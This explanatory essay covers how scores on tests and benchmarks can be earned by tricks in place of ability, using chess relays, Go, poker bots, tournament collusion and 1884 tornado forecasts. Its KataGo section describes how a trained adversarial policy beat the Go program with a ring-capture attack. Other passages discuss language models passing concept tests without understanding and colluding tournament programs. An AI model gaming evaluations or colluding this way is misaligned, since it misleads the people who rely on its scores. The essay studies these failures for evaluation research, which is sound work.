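# High scores without mastery: how tests of expertise can be passed by cheap tricks

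## What a high score is evidence of

Most judgements of expertise rest on scores. Universities admit students on exam results, investors choose fund managers by past returns, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish their models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. With a score, a judge doesn't have to watch someone work for years. But people and machines sometimes get a high score without the ability it suggests. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers study this as a problem of validity, which is how well a score supports the conclusions people draw from it.

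In 2004 the British illusionist Derren Brown played nine strong chess players at once on Channel 4 television, including four grandmasters, the highest title in chess. Brown, by his own account a bad player, won four games, lost three and drew two. ChessBase's *The magical chess experiment* (2004) explains that he had secretly paired eight of the players. When the player with the white pieces on one board moved, Brown made the same move as White on the partner board, then carried the partner's reply back to the first. The paired players were therefore playing each other, and Brown only had to remember and relay their moves.

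With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, this method gives one point out of two from each pair of boards, because a win on one means a loss on the other and a draw on one means a draw on both. Eight boards therefore give four points out of eight, whoever is playing. Brown's overall lead came from the ninth board, where he supposedly played a normal game and won. ChessBase doubted this, and a reader who had talked to Jonathan Levitt, one of the grandmasters, reported that Levitt suspected somebody was feeding Brown the moves. Relaying moves explains the score on the other eight boards, though in ordinary play, half the points against that field would indicate a player about as strong as the field.

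### Ability, score and strategy

The target ability is what a test, record or metric is meant to show, in this case skill at chess. The score is the resulting number, and the strategy is the procedure that produced it. Judges usually see the score and infer the ability from it without considering the strategy.

Testing specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure the "construct", and Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), warned against equating it with the score. Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, because the score depends on who is answering and in what setting as well as on the questions. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the ability. Its scores can also reflect things unrelated to the ability, some of which make the test easier. Messick called this "construct-irrelevant easiness",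 which occurs when stray clues in a task, or familiar material, let some people respond correctly without using the ability being tested.

A robust strategy keeps working when the details of the test or the opponents change but the underlying problem does not. A grandmaster who can play nine boards can also play one, or take Black on all of them. A non-robust strategy depends on such details and fails when they change. Brown needed paired boards, with White on one and Black on the other, and opponents who did not compare positions. On a single board, he would have had no moves to copy. Michael Larson's record win of $110,237 on the American game show *Press Your Luck* in 1984 also depended on such a detail. The lights on the supposedly random game board followed only five patterns, and Larson had studied them.

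A cheap trick is a non-robust strategy that is easier to acquire than the target ability and scores at least as well. The easier it is to acquire, the more people will use it. In an older story of the relay trick, also from ChessBase, a weak player challenged the world champion Alexander Alekhine and his rival Efim Bogoljubov to separate games by post, on terms that would earn him more for a win than he would pay for a loss. He passed each master's moves to the other, so he was sure of a profit whichever master won, and he only needed to be able to copy out moves.

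Both men were gaming, which means choosing actions for their effect on the score and not for what the score stands for. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are well-known warnings about gaming by people who are rewarded for hitting a target. A trick doesn't require that intent, though. One of Messick's examples is a sight-reading exam, which should show whether a musician can play unfamiliar music from the page. If the examiner happens to choose a piece that the candidate has drilled for years, the candidate plays it well and gets a high mark. Nobody has cheated, and the candidate may believe the mark was earned. But playing a piece already learned stops working as a strategy when the examiner picks a different one.

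Whether something counts as a trick depends on which ability the test is meant to measure, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems to contaminate scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers have treated it as part of a broader ability they call "mathematical power". Similarly, Brown's result was fairly good evidence of memory, though it was worthless as evidence of chess skill.

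The last term is the baseline, the score that can be reached without the target ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing gives a baseline of 25%. For eight games against masters, most people would estimate a baseline close to zero, but someone who knows the relay trick would put it at 50%. The estimate depends on which ways of scoring without the ability the judge knows about, so it can rise when a new trick is discovered.

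### What a pass is worth

A high score is evidence of expertise only to the extent that people without that expertise would have been unlikely to reach it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) gives a general form of this rule in *Severe Testing*, which she calls the severity requirement. Data count in favour of a claim only if the claim fits the data and would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false.

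Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on it:

P(master | pass) = P(pass | master) × P(master) ÷ [P(pass | master) × P(master) + P(pass | other) × P(other)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose one candidate in ten is a master, and 90% of masters pass but only 5% of non-masters do. Then suppose non-masters learn of a trick and their pass rate rises to 60%. The arithmetic for a thousand candidates is as follows.

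| | No trick | Known trick |
|---|---|---|
| Masters who pass (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Others who pass (of 900) | 45 | 540 |
| All who pass | 135 | 630 |
| Chance that a pass means mastery | 67% | 14% |

The test, the pass mark and the masters are the same in both columns, but the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 1.5. This ratio is the probability that a master passes divided by the probability that anyone else does, so a pass goes from strong evidence of mastery to very weak evidence. Even far fewer trick-users would make a pass much weaker evidence. If one in nineteen non-masters knew a trick that never failed, the pass rate among non-masters would double to 10%, and someone who passed would have only an even chance of being a master.

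Mayo criticizes tests that rely on likelihood ratios alone, and one of the objections fits this case closely. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, but both may be false. A single white swan fits the claim that 90% of swans are white infinitely better than the claim that all swans are black, but it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. An examiner who compares "this candidate is a master" with "this candidate was guessing" makes the same mistake, because the candidate may be neither. The figure for "others" in the formula has to cover everyone who is not a master, including those who use tricks.

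Mayo and Bayesians disagree about whether assessing a pass requires knowing how common masters are. Mayo's measure, severity, is how well a test has probed a claim. It depends on how often non-masters fail, which in the example is 95% of the time without the trick and 40% with it. A Bayesian also considers what proportion of the candidates are masters. If only one in a hundred were, a pass on the test without any trick would mean a 15% chance of mastery, although the test would be as demanding as before. An employer deciding whom to hire needs the Bayesian figure. But both calculations use the pass rate among non-masters, which the trick raises.

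What a high score shows also changes when a new kind of candidate takes an old test. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam can establish that someone has grasped a concept, despite the endless questions it leaves out, because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the error. The paper uses the term "keystones" for questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. A language model (an AI system that produces text) may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, and it can then answer all the keystones correctly and still have the concept wrong.

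Mancoridis and colleagues tested this on seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it still failed about 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and about as often to edit one correctly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so the rates are no guide to current systems. The argument does not depend on the rates. An exam's false passes were estimated, if at all, on human candidates, and nothing guarantees the same figure for a machine. (Philosophers differ on what understanding is, but the point holds for any ability that an exam samples.)

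### What the judge cannot see

If the judge could watch the strategy at work, the score would hardly matter. Anyone who had seen Brown's list of pairings would have stopped treating his wins as evidence of chess skill. But Levitt, who beat Brown, said afterwards that for about the first fifteen moves he felt he was facing a leading grandmaster, according to a Chess.com blog post titled *how an magician managed to beat some of englands best*. He was right about the quality of the moves, but they came from another strong player in the room, so they weren't evidence of Brown's own skill.

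Judges also see few cases. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 statistical models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out at age 15. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that when the organisers redrew the test cases at random from the same data, a different model came first at predicting school grades more than half the time, so the official winner owed its place partly to which cases were drawn. AI research often omits this uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 articles on AI benchmarks, and only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

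Testing people on more cases helps rule out luck, but it does much less to rule out tricks. If everyone in the earlier example sat the test twice, with fresh questions of the same type and independent luck each time, 81% of masters and 0.25% of non-masters would pass both times without a trick. A second pass would then raise the chance of mastery from 67% to 97%. But suppose about 58% of non-masters know a trick that never fails, which is enough to bring their pass rate to 60%. Two passes then mean a 13% chance of mastery, slightly less than after one pass, because masters sometimes fail and people using the trick never do. A long record of the same kind of success may only show that the trick is reliable.

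The conditions that a test leaves out are usually the ones the judge cares about. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat every conclusion from a benchmark as a score plus assumptions, and broader conclusions need more assumptions. Expecting the same performance on more questions from the same source requires test questions that are independent of the candidate, properly sampled and numerous enough. Expecting it on other tests also requires that performance stay stable when the material changes. A claim about the ability in general further requires that the tasks and the scoring rule capture what the ability consists of.

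Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers measured progress in image recognition for years. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Other researchers have found that performance drops sharply when the images are slightly corrupted. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are decent evidence of which model is better but poor evidence of how good any model is elsewhere. The scoring rule also let a model offer five labels per picture and counted it right if any one matched, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" was marked correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

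Comparing several tests gives some protection. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the usual requirement that scores on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise, there is little reason to think the benchmarks measure mathematics in particular. But two tests with the same weakness will also agree, so agreement is the strongest evidence when the tests have little in common apart from the ability they are meant to measure. Some benchmark designers now claim less for their scores. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as evidence of observed performance, not of underlying competence.

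### Two senses of "robust"

Decision theorists use "robust" slightly differently, to describe a plan whose results are acceptable across many possible states of the world. The RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) recommends such plans for decisions whose effects run decades ahead, because a policy tuned to the best available forecast may fail when the future brings a surprise. *Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an example from climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. For each combination they measured a policy's regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy for that case, and they looked for a policy whose regret stayed low throughout.

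The approach is meant for deep uncertainty, where people can list the possibilities but cannot say how likely each one is. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the worry that a policy that is best on one's favourite guess may turn out to be catastrophic on other guesses that the evidence has not ruled out.

A test, like a forecast, covers only one set of possible conditions. A candidate who prepares for its exact format is like a planner who optimises for a single forecast, and both do badly when conditions shift. But robustness in decision theory still differs from the robustness of expertise, because the two require good results over different ranges of conditions. A cautious plan can be acceptable in every future without any mastery behind it. Brown's relay was extremely robust in the decision theorist's sense. It guaranteed him half the points on those eight boards however the games went, whether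 he faced grandmasters or beginners, and no honest strategy open to him could guarantee nearly as much. A chess club looking for someone to play its top board needs good results over a different range of conditions, starting with a single game against one opponent.

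## Game strategies that win until an opponent looks for their weakness

A chess club choosing its top-board player has to consider opponents who will study the player's past games for mistakes they can provoke again. Good results against unprepared opponents are weak evidence of how the player would do against prepared ones, and game theorists have a measure for the difference.

### Exploitability

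The measure applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Let u(s, t) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses t. Every strategy has a worst opponent, the t that makes u(s, t) as small as possible. The value of the game, v, is the highest average that any strategy can guarantee against its own worst opponent. The exploitability of s is how far it falls short of that guarantee:

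exploitability(s) = v − min over t of u(s, t)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent, so that strategy has an exploitability of 0. Someone who always plays paper loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors, so the exploitability of always playing paper is 1, the highest possible.

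Suppose that ordinary players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against them, "always paper" wins half its games and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.25 a game, while random play earns 0. An opponent who notices the pattern will switch to scissors and win every time. The table gives the long-run averages for a player in a league with nine ordinary opponents and one who adapts.

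| Strategy | Against an ordinary opponent | Against the one who adapts | League average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary mix | 0 | −0.25 | −0.025 | 0.25 |

The most exploitable strategy of the three finishes above the unexploitable one. Each further opponent who adapts would lower its score by 0.125, so it would no longer lead with two adapting opponents among the ten, and with three it would lose points overall. Its rank depends on who else entered, as rank can in forecasting contests.

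"Always paper" does rest on a correct observation about the other players, and random play throws that information away. Which of them is better depends on whether opponents can work out what the player is doing. A puzzle in the blog post *Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal* shows why. A robber who knows the player's method picks two different numbers, and a coin flip decides which one the player sees. The player must say whether it is the larger. With a fixed rule such as "say larger if it's above zero", the player is right only half the time if the robber picks two positive numbers. The solution is to take any function f that keeps increasing and stays between 0 and 1, and to say "larger" with probability f(x) on seeing x. If the numbers are a and b, with b the larger, the chance of being right is

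½ f(b) + ½ (1 − f(a)) = ½ + ½ (f(b) − f(a))

which is above one half for every pair. The robber can shrink the advantage by choosing numbers that are close together, but can't remove it. As a commenter on the post points out, a fixed rule is fine when the opponent isn't strategic.

In large games, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2020) notes that researchers fall back on substitutes, such as whether human players can beat a program. Poker has a better substitute, called local best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) used it to test programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game that can have more than 10^160 decision points. Local best response has access to the strategy of the program it plays against. After each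 of the program's bets, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hand the program could hold. It then makes the bet that would be most profitable if nobody bet again. Because it plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than the best possible opponent would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

In matches among the top three programs of 2016, no program won by more than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets). Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the competition, including that year's second and third, against local best response, which has access to its opponent's strategy. All four lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand. By their results, these were some of the best poker programs in the world, but they would have lost less to this opponent by folding every hand, which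 loses 750 thousandths per hand.

The competition results also did not show which programs were harder to exploit. Slumbot finished second and Act1 third, but *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the two were statistically indistinguishable head to head and that Act1 was less exploitable by an estimated 1.3 big blinds per game.

A search can miss a weakness, though. Lisý and Bowling tested another program, built around only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to the same sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a perfect opponent under that limit would have won 90. When it could choose among 56 betting options, it won 2,403.

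### The attack on KataGo

The best-known case is in Go, where two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its "liberties". KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in the early 2020s, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. KataGo plays better when the search examines more positions per move.

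In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then let KataGo search more and more deeply.

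The first adversary won by exploiting a detail of the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked that attack, they repeated the training and got an adversary that used a different one. Training this second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions a move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than any human. At 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

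The attack starts with a small group of the adversary's stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary is otherwise a very poor player. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank in a month on a public server, where it played over 2,300 games. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Rating the adversary on its games against KataGo would be the same mistake as rating Derren Brown's chess on his wins over grandmasters.

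People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help, winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Finding the method had taken more than 2,200 days of processor time, but learning it from the game records was far easier than outplaying KataGo in the normal way, which no human could do.

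### Defences and later results

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

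| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | No ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same program | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
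| Same program | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. A given attacker usually won less often when the defender searched more, and new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended KataGo. But the attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Both programs that had practised against the attack could reliably beat the original adversary, so a test made up of known attacks would have made the weakness look almost fixed.

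*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games started from 24 positions with rings already on the board, the original adversary won 23.91% against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The mixed network judged rings better, but the result is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't train a new adversary against it, a test that the earlier defences failed.

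In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one (Kang, 2026, *Shin Jin-seo's Comeback Win over KataGo*). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026, *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo*). In the second game Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence to use up space and protect his lead. Go programs used to misplay that opening, but developers had fixed the problem years before. Shin seems to have won through ordinary good play with an advantage, and the same approach would probably have worked against other strong opponents.

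A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". Phoenix's *Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI* (2026) reports him saying that when the human plays messy moves, the program follows along, and the human can win even after giving it nine stones. His remark is much weaker evidence than a thousand recorded games, but it fits what Pelrine did and suggests that the weakness remains after several years of attempts to fix it.

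### A missing concept or an ordinary blind spot

Tseng and colleagues interpret these defeats as showing that the programs lack a concept any amateur has. They write that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes even after training on many examples where the shape decides the game. Wu suggested a mechanism in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*. To count a group's liberties, a convolutional network has to pass running totals from stone to neighbouring stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. When Wu edited positions to break the ring and left the rest of the fight unchanged, the misjudgement disappeared.

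The transformer experiment later showed that convolution can't be the whole cause. Wu had also pointed to a lack of data. Large, vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a program that learns from its own games would gain almost nothing by learning to handle them.

The other reading is that every finite player has blind spots. Wang and colleagues say they knew KataGo must have some, because Go has about 10^172 positions, too many for anyone to calculate perfect play. Wu makes a related point in *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the defence experiments. Fights around rings vary in the size of the ring, the liberties on each side, whether the group inside is alive, and much else, so there are an enormous number of cases. Races to capture in general also vary enormously, and professionals who study them all their lives still sometimes get them wrong. KataGo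 learns ordinary races well because it encounters them constantly, but too little of that knowledge carries over to rings.

The second reading is surely true, but it explains less. It explains why some opponent could beat KataGo, but not why a beginner-level one could. A commenter in *Go has been un-solved* argues that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, must have flaws too, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it by playing millions of games against a copy of Carlsen that doesn't learn from them, so there's no human figure to compare with KataGo's.

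A player's response after someone points out the weakness is better evidence. Tseng and colleagues say that it's easy to teach novices to defend against the attack, and that the variations make little difference to a human. KataGo practised on ring positions for more than a year and then lost to a larger ring. In the nine-round experiment, the program mostly kept its old defences as it learned new ones, although another commenter had predicted that it would forget them and that such training would only move the weakness around. With a modest amount of search, each defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the final one still lost to new ones. The program seems to have learned defences case by case without finding the general rule, which favours the first reading for rings, though whether lacking a concept means lacking understanding is a further question.

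The attack without a ring fits the second reading better. It depends on a rule against repeating a board position, which almost never matters in the shape the attack uses. Wu calls it a blind spot two or three moves deep, and more search fixes it fairly easily.

### Contests won through the entry rules

The Go adversary had to beat its opponent on the board. In some tournaments, the weakness is in how the organisers run the event.

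In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The game isn't zero-sum, so exploitability as defined above doesn't apply. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to a tournament in which each program played the game repeatedly against all the others, and the highest total score won. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results before running a second, larger tournament, so entrants knew what they had to beat, but tit for tat won again. Researchers took this as evidence about how cooperation can survive among self-interested strangers, and such tournaments became a standard way to evaluate new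 strategies.

An anniversary contest for the iterated prisoner's dilemma drew 233 entries in 2004, according to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020). Teams could submit several entries, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes how they worked. Each program opened with a set sequence of five to ten moves so that the others could recognise it. After that, a few favoured programs always defected against their teammates, and the rest always cooperated and let them collect 5 points a move. Southampton took the top three places.

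If a favoured program gets 5 points a move from 50 such helpers and the normal 3 from 150 other opponents, it averages (50 × 5 + 150 × 3) ÷ 200 = 3.5. A program that establishes cooperation with every opponent averages 3. The extra half point comes entirely from the team's own entries and would vanish if each team could enter only one. The scheme also fails if strategies multiply or die out according to their scores, because the low-scoring helpers disappear and the favoured programs lose their extra points. Axelrod had tried that kind of simulation on the entries to his own tournament, and tit for tat did well.

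Some people complained that the Southampton team had broken the spirit of the game, in which the two prisoners can't communicate. Other entrants disagreed, including Wolfgang Slany, who had entered a group strategy called CosaNostra in a contest as early as 1988. He and a co-author argue in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that people's behaviour towards each other often depends on how they are related, so collusion makes the game a richer model of society. They also expect group strategies to dominate all future contests, because designers can disguise them as independent entries as subtly as they like. If so, limiting entries per team wouldn't be enough to prevent collusion.

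A computer program had found similar loopholes in a game's rules two decades earlier. In 1981 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game in which players designed space fleets on a fixed budget and sent them into battle. Lenat had no experience of the game. His program Eurisko, which invented rules of thumb and kept the ones that worked, fought simulated battles every night, and Lenat discarded the poor results in the morning. Most entrants brought around 20 ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules at short notice for 1982, but Lenat won again with a new fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships when they would have slowed the rest down. The organisers then told him they would stop holding the tournament if he won again, and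 he didn't come back. Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko the rest.

### Whether using the rules is mastery

An obvious objection to calling these strategies tricks is that the rules of a game are the whole problem it sets. Someone who finds a winning fleet that experienced players had overlooked has understood the rules better than they did, and it's odd to hold that against the winner. *Go has been un-solved* makes the same case for Pelrine, arguing that people win at Go by knowing things their opponents don't, and that beating Carlsen at chess with an opening found by a computer still counts as beating him.

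The objection is right about the game itself. A score can only be gamed if it stands for something beyond the game. When two friends play *Traveller* for fun, the result doesn't stand for anything else, so there is nothing to fake. There is something to fake when a researcher uses a tournament to find out which behaviour succeeds among strangers, or when a buyer uses a win rate to choose a program. Southampton found an excellent way to win a contest that accepts 60 entries from one team, but its win didn't answer Axelrod's question about which behaviour succeeds among strangers.

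The first Go adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, giving KataGo an easy win. Computer Go uses a stricter rule that leaves them on the board, where they stop the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo had trained under that rule and was configured to use it, so it lost fairly. Still, hardly anyone would conclude that the adversary was better at surrounding territory, and the researchers blocked the attack and looked for another.

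Organisers may not have decided what a score measures until an unusual entry wins. Slany and his critics, for example, disagreed about what the prisoner's dilemma should model. A complaint that the winner broke the spirit of the game can be a valid objection to treating the score as evidence, or it can simply express disappointment at losing.

Eurisko's 1981 fleet was fitted to one rule book, but the method that produced it, with Lenat's help, worked again under changed rules. The second win is good evidence of skill at designing fleets for whatever rules the organisers set, but it would be poor evidence that either of them knew how to command a real fleet, because an admiral who sank his own damaged ships would have to consider their crews.

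## High accuracy from always predicting the usual outcome

Eurisko's fleets and the Southampton team's helper programs took work to design, but some tests can be passed with a trick that takes almost none. When one of two possible answers is nearly always right, a candidate can score highly by giving that answer every time. The score depends on the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs overall. If it rains on one day in fifty, someone who always predicts a dry day will be right 98% of the time. Meteorologists debated this problem in 1884 over a set of tornado forecasts.

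### The Finley affair

In 1882 the US Army Signal Corps put Sergeant John P. Finley in charge of investigating tornadoes and finding ways to forecast them (Geelhart, *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*). From March to May 1884, Finley used the day's weather maps to judge whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. He treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996) adds up the results in *The Finley Affair*.

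| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured his success by the percentage of forecasts that came true. For the whole period that is (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803, or 96.6%.

A month after Finley published, someone signing as "G" pointed out in a letter to *Science* that an "ignoramus" could average 95% by predicting no tornadoes all season. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, but there is no proof. Gilbert made the same point under his own name in September. Someone who had forecast "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time, making 51 mistakes compared with Finley's 95.

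In a passage that Halbert (2021) reprints in *Library Series*, Gilbert says that Finley's work shows encouraging progress. But he objected to counting forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of a common one as if they were equally difficult. Finley had written that both kinds required careful study. That may have been true of the way he worked, but a forecaster could score well without any study by always predicting the common event.

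Finley could even have raised his score by discarding tornado forecasts at random. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) calculates that if he had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and kept the forecast only on heads, he would have correctly forecast about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but his percentage correct would have risen to 97.4%.

### Three corrections

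Within six months of Finley's paper, three people had proposed better measures. Gilbert began by leaving out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. That left 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both. Finley was right in 28 of them, for a score of 28 ÷ 123 = 0.228.

Some of those 28 could have been luck. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random would have been right 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.82 times on average. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the fraction:

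(28 − 1.82) ÷ (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a different route. He imagined a forecaster who puts a proportion *i* of the questions to an infallible witness and the rest to an ignorant one, who answers "tornado" a fixed proportion *j* of the time whatever the weather. What value of *i* would produce Finley's results? When a tornado is coming, the infallible witness always forecasts it and the ignorant one sometimes does. When none is coming, only the ignorant witness gives false alarms. So

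28 ÷ 51 = *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* = 0.549

72 ÷ 2,752 = (1 − *i*)*j* = 0.026

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *i* = 0.523. Finley did as well as someone who consulted an infallible witness about 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time.

The mathematician Myrick Doolittle thought that success should depend both on the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 out of 51, and on the share of his tornado forecasts that came true, 28 out of 100. He multiplied the two fractions, after taking the 1.82 lucky hits out of every count:

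(28 − 1.82) ÷ (51 − 1.82) × (28 − 1.82) ÷ (100 − 1.82) = 0.532 × 0.267 = 0.142

A constant forecast of "no tornado" has no hits, no false alarms and no lucky hits to subtract. Gilbert's measure therefore gives it 0 ÷ 51 = 0, and Peirce's gives it 0 ÷ 51 − 0 ÷ 2,752 = 0. Forecasting a tornado every time also scores 0 on both. Doolittle's measure is undefined for the "no tornado" forecast because it divides by the number of tornado forecasts, which is zero.

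### Why the measures disagree

The three corrected scores for the same 2,803 forecasts range from 0.142 to 0.523, and all of them indicate that Finley did better than chance. Murphy shows that all three are built on the same quantity, 28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23, which would be zero if forecasts and tornadoes were unrelated. Each score divides this quantity by something different, so the same mistake lowers each score by a different amount.

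| Measure | Finley's results | With 144 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Gilbert | 0.216 | 0.130 |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0.497 |
| Doolittle | 0.142 | 0.077 |

Peirce's score barely changes, because it divides the false alarms by the 2,752 quiet cases. Stephenson considers this a weakness of the measure. Gilbert's and Doolittle's scores fall by 40% or more, because both compare the false alarms with a much smaller number of cases. Doolittle's score is also low because it equals the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and that correlation is 0.377.

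Meteorologists now use "skill score" for any measure that compares a forecaster with a baseline. The usual form is

skill = (score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

Choosing a baseline is difficult because different baselines can give opposite results. In 1888 Doolittle applied a correction of this type to Finley's percentage correct. Someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random would be right 94.7% of the time, and against that baseline Finley's skill is 0.355. But always forecasting no tornado takes no more knowledge than random guessing and is right 98.2% of the time. Against that baseline his skill is −0.863. Doolittle himself thought the original percentage was worthless because it averaged two very different kinds of forecast, and that removing chance from it only made the worthlessness "less apparent".

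Finley did have skill, even though he would have had a higher percentage correct by always forecasting no tornado. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and less than 1% of his forecasts of no tornado. Stephenson puts the standard error of the Peirce score at 0.069, so Finley's score of 0.523 is more than seven standard errors above zero, too far to be explained by luck.

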